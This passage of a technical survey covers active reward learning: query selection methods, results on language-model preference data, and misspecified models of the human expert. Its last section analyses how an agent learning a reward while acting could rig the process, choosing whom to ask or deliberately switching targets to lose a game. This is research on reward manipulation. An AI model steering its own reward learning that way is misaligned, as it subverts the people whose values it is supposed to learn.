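| At random | 958 |
| By mutual information (EIG) | 563 |
| By boundary lookahead | 413 |

At two minutes per question, lookahead would save about 18 hours per user compared with random choice, but it would still take nearly 14 hours, which few people would accept. The totals are so high because the test gives equal weight to comparisons between nearly equal outcomes. When the rewards differed more, the learner with lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions. The counts are estimates interpolated from average learning curves, not averages of each user's count.

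Mutual information needed fewer questions than random choice when there were few outcomes, but more at the highest number tested. The paper suggests that, with many outcomes, candidate rewards disagree most in regions where the learner has hardly any data. A question there may settle a disagreement between extrapolations without improving predictions elsewhere. Mutual information also did worse than random choice on the easiest comparisons and led to worse predictions of the outcomes. Lookahead avoided these problems because its score measures improvement across a set of settings.

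Noisier users needed more questions under every method, but the relative advantage of active selection grew. In the one-number problem, noise reduced this advantage because all thresholds became about equally uninformative. In this simulation, random queries are often poor, and selecting queries by mutual information helps the learner avoid questions whose answers would be mostly noise.

### Language-model data and random selection

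A company that trains a language model may pay for a very large number of human comparisons, so even a modest saving would be valuable. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons with an ensemble of language reward models did no better than choosing them at random. They suspected the reward models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model.

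Zhao and Jun had more success with a linear reward. They used Anthropic's public set of comparisons between helpful and harmless responses, took features from Google's Gemma 2 language model without retraining it, and fitted only the last layer. The learners chose comparisons in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted people's choices more accurately than random selection and four active methods. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. Asking about the pair with the smallest estimated gap started slowly, because those estimates are poor at first, but nearly caught up. The greedy rule combines these two criteria, which may be why it did well throughout.

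*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that active selection gave little or no benefit over random sampling when whole language models were trained with online direct preference optimization. In this method, the model keeps generating pairs of responses and learns directly from comparisons between them, without a separate reward model. The result held with four kinds of AI judge, including GPT-5. According to the paper, active selection adds little because the model's own responses already provide plenty of useful comparisons and because the model has already learned so much in pretraining.

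The two papers' results are compatible because they test different things. Zhao and Jun fit a small number of weights to a fixed collection of comparisons, which is close to the setting where theory predicts a benefit. The other paper trains all of a model's parameters on responses that change as it learns. It also tests only one active strategy, which picks prompts by entropy and then filters the pairs by the gap in their estimated rewards. Like volume removal, entropy doesn't distinguish noise from uncertainty that the learner could resolve, so a score based on EIG might do better. The models had at most seven billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of 2026, where stronger pretraining might leave even less to gain.

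### Whether a better reward model gave a better policy

The methods in Zhou and Biyik's comparison differed clearly in how well they predicted the expert's answers, but the policies trained on the rewards they learned performed about equally well. Each policy matched or fell slightly short of one trained on the true reward, so even the less accurate reward models were apparently good enough for these tasks.

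In the wearable-robot simulation, boundary lookahead learned the reward with fewer questions than mutual information, but after 1,000 questions the two led to similarly good settings. When the researchers restricted which settings the robot could use, lookahead led to the best choices across 210 sets of restrictions. With fewer settings available, the robot may have to choose among options that were not part of the unrestricted optimum, so the learner needs an accurate reward over a wider range.

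Zhao and Jun ran a test close to evaluating a policy. For each of 1,000 prompts, they used the learned reward to pick one of eight responses from a language model, then scored the pick with two larger reward models. Responses picked with the greedy rule's reward scored higher on average than those picked with any other method's reward, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. The advantage over D-optimal design was small. They did not train a language model on the learned reward, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

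## When the prior or the model of the expert is wrong

In most of the simulations so far, the expert followed the same model that the learner used to interpret the answers. A real person will depart from that model and may have a reward function that is not among the learner's candidates. Errors in the model or the prior affect an active learner twice, because it uses them to interpret each answer and to choose the next question.

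### A true reward outside the candidates

A candidate reward with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, so a learner that left out the true reward has to settle on something else. Suppose the mud's true weight is −2, but the learner considers only 0 and −4. Over many answers, the average change in the log odds between two candidates R₁ and R₂ approaches

$$\sum_q f_q\Big[D(p_q\,\|\,p_{q,R_2})-D(p_q\,\|\,p_{q,R_1})\Big]$$

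Here $f_q$ is the share of queries that are q, $p_q$ is the expert's actual probability distribution over answers to q, and $p_{q,R}$ is the distribution that candidate R predicts. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\,\|\,p')=\sum p\ln(p/p')$, which grows as p′ gets worse at predicting answers that follow p. The learner becomes certain of the candidate that best predicts the expert's answers, on average over the queries it asked.

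The table applies this to two layouts of the three-row mud grid. The learner sees only the expert's first move, and β = 1.

| | No walls | Middle square of the second row walled off |
|---|---|---|
| Expert goes down | 57% | 25% |
| Prediction if mud is harmless | 15% | 15% |
| Prediction if mud's weight is −4 | 91% | 71% |
| Candidate the learner settles on | −4 | harmless |
| Best route under the true weight | detour | through the mud |

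In each layout, the learner becomes certain of a wrong weight that happens to produce the right route there but produces the wrong route in the other layout.

The choice of queries therefore determines which error the learner makes. The layout without walls has the higher EIG at any odds, so a learner that maximises EIG settles on −4 without ever putting up the wall. A learner that alternates between the layouts concludes that mud is harmless. If the apprentice later works equally often in both layouts, it loses an average of 0.55 after active selection and 0.15 after alternation.

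In general, actively chosen data don't follow the distribution of the situations where the learner will use its model. This does no harm to a Bayesian learner whose candidate rewards and model of the expert are right, because the probability of choosing each query cancels in the posterior. But if either is wrong, the learner fits the queries it asked at the expense of those it didn't ask. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) finds that the bias can hurt models with few parameters, such as linear regression, but can help neural networks with more parameters than they need, because it acts as a regularizer.

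One correction is to give more weight to answers from situations the learner sampled too rarely. In the mud example, giving the two layouts equal total weight would lead the learner to conclude that mud is harmless. But reweighting can't make up for a layout the learner never chose, so the learner must have some chance of asking every question. Reweighting also leaves other errors in place. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes this sampling bias from overfitting, which arises when a model is evaluated on its training data.

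A learner can also exclude the true reward by leaving out a feature. In the wearable-robot simulation of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, leaving out outcomes that users cared about sharply increased errors in predicting their preferences, while adding irrelevant outcomes increased them only modestly. The paper recommends keeping any outcome that could plausibly matter.

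### Too much trust in each answer

A learner can also consider the right candidates but misjudge how often the expert errs. If it assumes that 2% of answers are wrong, one answer multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.02 = 49. If 12% are actually wrong, the factor should be only 0.88/0.12, or about 7. A learner that starts at even odds and stops at 95% confidence would stop after one answer and be wrong 12% of the time.

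The one-number problem can again illustrate how a wrong answer affects later questions. The mud penalty is between 0 and 1, and the learner always asks about the median of its posterior. The true penalty is above 0.5, but the expert answers the first question wrongly. The table shows the probability that the learner assigns to a penalty above 0.5 if all later answers are correct.

| Correct answers since the mistake | Learner assumes 2% errors | Learner assumes 12% errors |
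|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 4% | 21% |
| 2 | 8% | 37% |
| 3 | 15% | 65% |
| 4 | 30% | |
| 5 | 58% | |

The overconfident learner asks five questions in the wrong half before it returns to the correct half, while the learner that is given the true error rate asks three. An expert who errs 12% of the time gives five correct answers in a row only 53% of the time.

Asking about 0.5 again would be quicker, because one correct answer would bring the odds back to even. But under the overconfident learner's model, the expected information gain from that question is only 0.10 bits, compared with 0.86 bits from the median. The mistake is also hard to detect from the answers, because the model gives both answers to every median question a probability of one half, which makes every sequence of answers equally likely.

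Overestimating the expert's error rate is safer than underestimating it. If the learner assumes a 12% error rate and the true rate is 2%, it is less confident than it could be and asks more questions than it needs to.

With a Boltzmann-rational expert, a wrong β can be harmless given unlimited data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that the learner still ranks all policies correctly, because it can compensate by rescaling the reward.

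This works only if the candidates include the rescaled reward. On the mud grid they don't, because the goal's weight is fixed at 10. If the mud's true weight is −4, the true β is 1, and the learner sees many moves from the start square, it infers a mud weight of −2.2 when it assumes β = 5 and −6.3 when it assumes β = 0.5.

The expert's moves from the bottom right square would show that the learner's β is wrong. With β = 1, the expert goes left there 13% of the time, while a learner that assumes β = 5 predicts this about once in 13,000 moves. But an active learner with a fixed β never queries that square, because the answer gives no information about the mud. A passive learner might observe these moves by chance.

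*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a less favourable conclusion about a wrong β. Its appendix extends the transfer bound to experts who behave as if they had a slightly different reward. The regret then includes an extra term that no number of demonstrations removes. For a wrong β, this term is at most proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}}-1\Big)^2$$

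so an error of 10% contributes a hundredth as much as an error of 100%. The two results differ because they measure success differently. Skalse and Abate rank policies by ordinary return, which is unaffected by the reward's scale. In the other paper the value includes a bonus for randomness, so an apprentice with the wrong scale acts too randomly or not randomly enough.

### How small errors can become large ones

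A wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can do more damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that even a slight error in either assumption can leave the inferred reward 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated. This holds for perfect, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularized experts.

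The cause is potential shaping, which is undetectable only at one particular discount factor. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.9 and the true value is 0.91. Shaping with a potential Φ adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, and we can rewrite this as

$$\big[0.91\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]-0.01\,\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets does not affect an expert with γ = 0.91, but the last part does. If Φ is 1,000 in one state and 0 elsewhere, the last part is a penalty of 10 for every arrival in that state. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 cannot determine whether this penalty is part of the reward.

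The example needs a reward in the hundreds, which a sensible prior would make very unlikely. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward.

Arbitrarily small changes in the expert's action frequencies can provably lead to inferred rewards that are as far apart as possible. This result depends on a distance measure that ignores the scale of the rewards. An expert who chooses an action 50.1% of the time seems to prefer it slightly, and one who chooses it 49.9% of the time seems to prefer the alternative slightly. The measure treats this difference as a complete reversal, although an apprentice would lose very little by picking the wrong action.

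Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they too find a bad worst case. For any dataset with continuous actions, they construct an expert who is very close to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the one the learner infers. They consider such an expert unlikely in practice, because its behaviour is changed at exactly the actions that appear in the data.

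Their positive result assumes that the data identify the reward parameters θ, and that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of θ, with curvature at least c. The expected squared error in the learner's estimate is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\times\,\text{average KL divergence between the expert and the model}$$

so a better model of the expert guarantees a smaller bound on the error. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for an expert who discounts the future too heavily, but that bound is loose. With four actions and rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9 could produce a divergence of up to 7.3 by their formula. The divergence between a nearly certain choice among four actions and a random one is only about 1.4.

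In one study, small errors in the model of the expert led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers simulated experts who underestimated randomness, cared too little about the future or were still learning the task. They also trained a policy to imitate 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they did not allow for gravity. As the researchers blended more of this policy into the learner's model, the inferred landing spot became more accurate. Each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, and a real learner would not have the imitation policy to blend in.

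These results are consistent because Skalse and Abate's large errors under a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics lie in directions of the reward that the data do not determine, and Hong and colleagues assume that there are no such directions. A reward with a few parameters that strongly affect the expert's behaviour should therefore tolerate a slightly wrong model, while an unrestricted reward might not.

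Large errors in the model of the expert, however, can mislead the learner. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated experts with various biases and found that wrongly treating them as Boltzmann-rational impaired inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted expert takes a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

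### Options the expert never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the expert considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

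Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four grids with lava. They compared each learner with one that knew the expert's real options, so negative regret means the wrong assumption helped.

| Options the learner assumes | Best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | in both sets | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and others | in both sets | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and others | in both sets | −0.001 |
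| All the real ones and others | not open to the expert | 0.23 |
| Some of the real ones and others | not open to the expert | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the average of 2.06 comes from a few very bad cases. In the worst one, the expert had only poor routes and chose the least bad, but the learner assumed that better routes were also available. It therefore inferred that the expert wanted long walks through lava, when the expert wanted to avoid them.

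Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, since this makes the worst row less likely. But their two realistic examples show that this can also do harm. The peanut robot erred by assuming too many options. In a further experiment, simulated experts considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner assumed they had also considered others, which produced a regret of 0.67.

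Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because the learner shows the expert both options. The expert may still overlook something in a trajectory, but the learner doesn't have to infer which trajectories the expert was considering.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to infer β together with the reward, as the learner did in the wearable-robot simulation. Its reward model predicted over 92% of preferences correctly when simulated users were modeled with three families of functions that differed from the learner's own. The simulation did not compare a learned β with a fixed one, so the result doesn't show how much learning β helped. Inferring a person's biases in general is harder. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others tried this from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge.

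Asking the expert the same question twice tests the assumed error rate. If the expert errs 2% of the time, the two answers should disagree about 4% of the time. At an error rate of 12%, they should disagree about 21% of the time. Four or more disagreements in 20 repeated questions would be strong evidence against the 2% assumption, because that many would occur less than 1% of the time if it were true. The test assumes that people answer afresh instead of repeating what they remember saying.

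The learner should test its predictions on questions that it didn't select for their uncertainty, such as random ones. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot return to a safe default policy if it sees a choice that is impossible under its model.

Random or rotating queries do somewhat worse than actively chosen ones if the model is right. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using up to half the budget for rotation raised the final regret by at most 30% on the unevenly diverse lists. That increase seems acceptable if rotation protects against a wrong model, but the experiment didn't test this protection because its experts matched the learner's model.

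Broadening the prior is the direct remedy for a missing reward. If the mud learner also considered −2, it would settle on the true weight in either layout. In the wearable-robot simulation, the Gaussian process kept improving after a linear reward model had stopped improving. But a broader prior also includes more rewards that fit the data equally well, and these make small errors in the discount factor or dynamics dangerous. A learner with a broad prior therefore needs both more answers and more varied environments.

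### Can behaviour separate values from irrationality?

All these remedies assume something about the link between the expert's values and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could also infer how values lead to behaviour. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The learner knows the person's policy π completely and looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

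Every reward belongs to some such pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. At least three pairs fit any policy:

- a person with no preferences whose planner always produces π
- a person who gets a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes and picks the action with the highest immediate reward
- a person who gets −1 for each of those actions and picks the action with the lowest immediate reward

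If the expert walks round the mud, they might dislike mud and plan well, or like mud and plan in a way that avoids what they like. Observing them in more environments does not help show which is true, because both explanations can predict the same behaviour in every environment, leaving their relative odds unchanged.

One might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an explanation. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy, and a short program can build any of the three pairs above from the policy. With constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the lengths of these extra steps,

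$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1,\qquad K(\text{strange pair})\le K(\pi)+c_2$$

The strange pairs are therefore within $c_1+c_2$ bits of the simplest possible explanation. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes, which the policy alone doesn't show. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions, so the opposite values are about as simple as the true ones.

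The constants depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some contrived languages the result is false. Their argument about reversed signs also allows a simplicity prior to modestly favour the original explanation. If writing in the reversals took ten extra bits, the prior would favour the original by about a thousand to one. But that advantage would come entirely from the prior, and it would not rule out the explanation that the person has no preferences.

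The argument leaves open the possibility of learning values from behaviour, but the learner needs an assumption about rationality that behaviour cannot supply. One such assumption is the Boltzmann-rational model's requirement that β be positive, which rules out an expert who systematically chooses the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions a learner could adopt.

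Another reply is to treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking time. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard in practice and assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

Active queries can help the learner choose between specific, limited explanations of the expert's behavior. If the expert may have missed the short route, the learner can show both routes and ask for a comparison. If the expert may be short-sighted, the learner can move the reward closer. It can also test the expert's reliability at the bottom right square, as before. But the learner still has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Asking "do you like mud?" doesn't help if the planner also governs speech, because a person who likes mud and plans perversely would say no.

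### Can a learner steer what it learns?

A system that acts on the reward it is learning might prefer some answers to others. If the mud turned out to be harmless, for example, the apprentice could take the short path and collect more reward. Bayes' rule prevents the learner from expecting any query to favour that conclusion. For any query q, the average posterior probability of R over the possible answers is

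$$\sum_y P(y\mid q)\,P(R\mid y,q)=\sum_y P(R)\,P(y\mid q,R)=P(R)$$

On the mud grid, when the learner gives penalized mud a 50% probability, asking the expert for a move at the start raises that probability to 86% or lowers it to 10%, depending on the reply. The average of the two, weighted by the probability of each reply, is exactly 50%. The learner's choice of question therefore affects how much it will learn but can't make it expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction.

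This protection depends on the learner's model of the expert. If the mud's true weight is −2, one query without walls raises the probability of the −4 candidate from 50% to 53% on average, while one query with the wall lowers it to 40% on average. Someone who understood the expert better than the learner did could therefore choose layouts that push the learner's belief in either direction.

Whether the learner has a reason to ask also depends on the update rule. Under Ramachandran and Amir's formula, which omits the softmax denominator, a step down leaves the probability that mud is penalized at 50%, and a step right lowers it to 2%. The average after asking is 27%, so a learner that benefits from believing the mud is harmless would have a reason to ask.

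Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse such failures with the example of a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as their reward function. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1. What asking does depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
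|---|---|
| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | None, because either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each banker or doctor, independently and equally likely | Can change the answer, but not the odds the child expects |
| Mother banker, father doctor, and the child knows it | The child picks the career |

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if no policy changes the expected reward function, as in the first two rows, and "riggable" otherwise. They call it "uninfluenceable" if the environment alone determines the reward and the agent's actions only reveal it, as in the first row.

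A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under either reward function. Asking her then gives 9 under the banker reward function and 0 under the doctor one, while asking the father gives 10 and 1. Asking the father is better under both, but the child asks the mother, because she will say "banker", which gives 9, and the father will say "doctor", which gives 1.

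An unriggable learning process is not enough protection either. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side's victory instead. This leaves the expected reward function unchanged, since a white win and a black win are each rewarded half the time either way. But the agent has a reason to switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

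The danger arises when the same system learns the reward and benefits from what it learns. A learner that picks queries only for their expected information gain (EIG) doesn't benefit from either answer about whether the mud is harmless. An agent that learns while it acts needs an uninfluenceable learning process, in which the expert's answers are evidence about values that the agent's questions cannot change. Bayesian reward learning is uninfluenceable if the candidate rewards describe what the expert already wants, but not if the questions change what the expert wants and the learner adopts the new values as its target.
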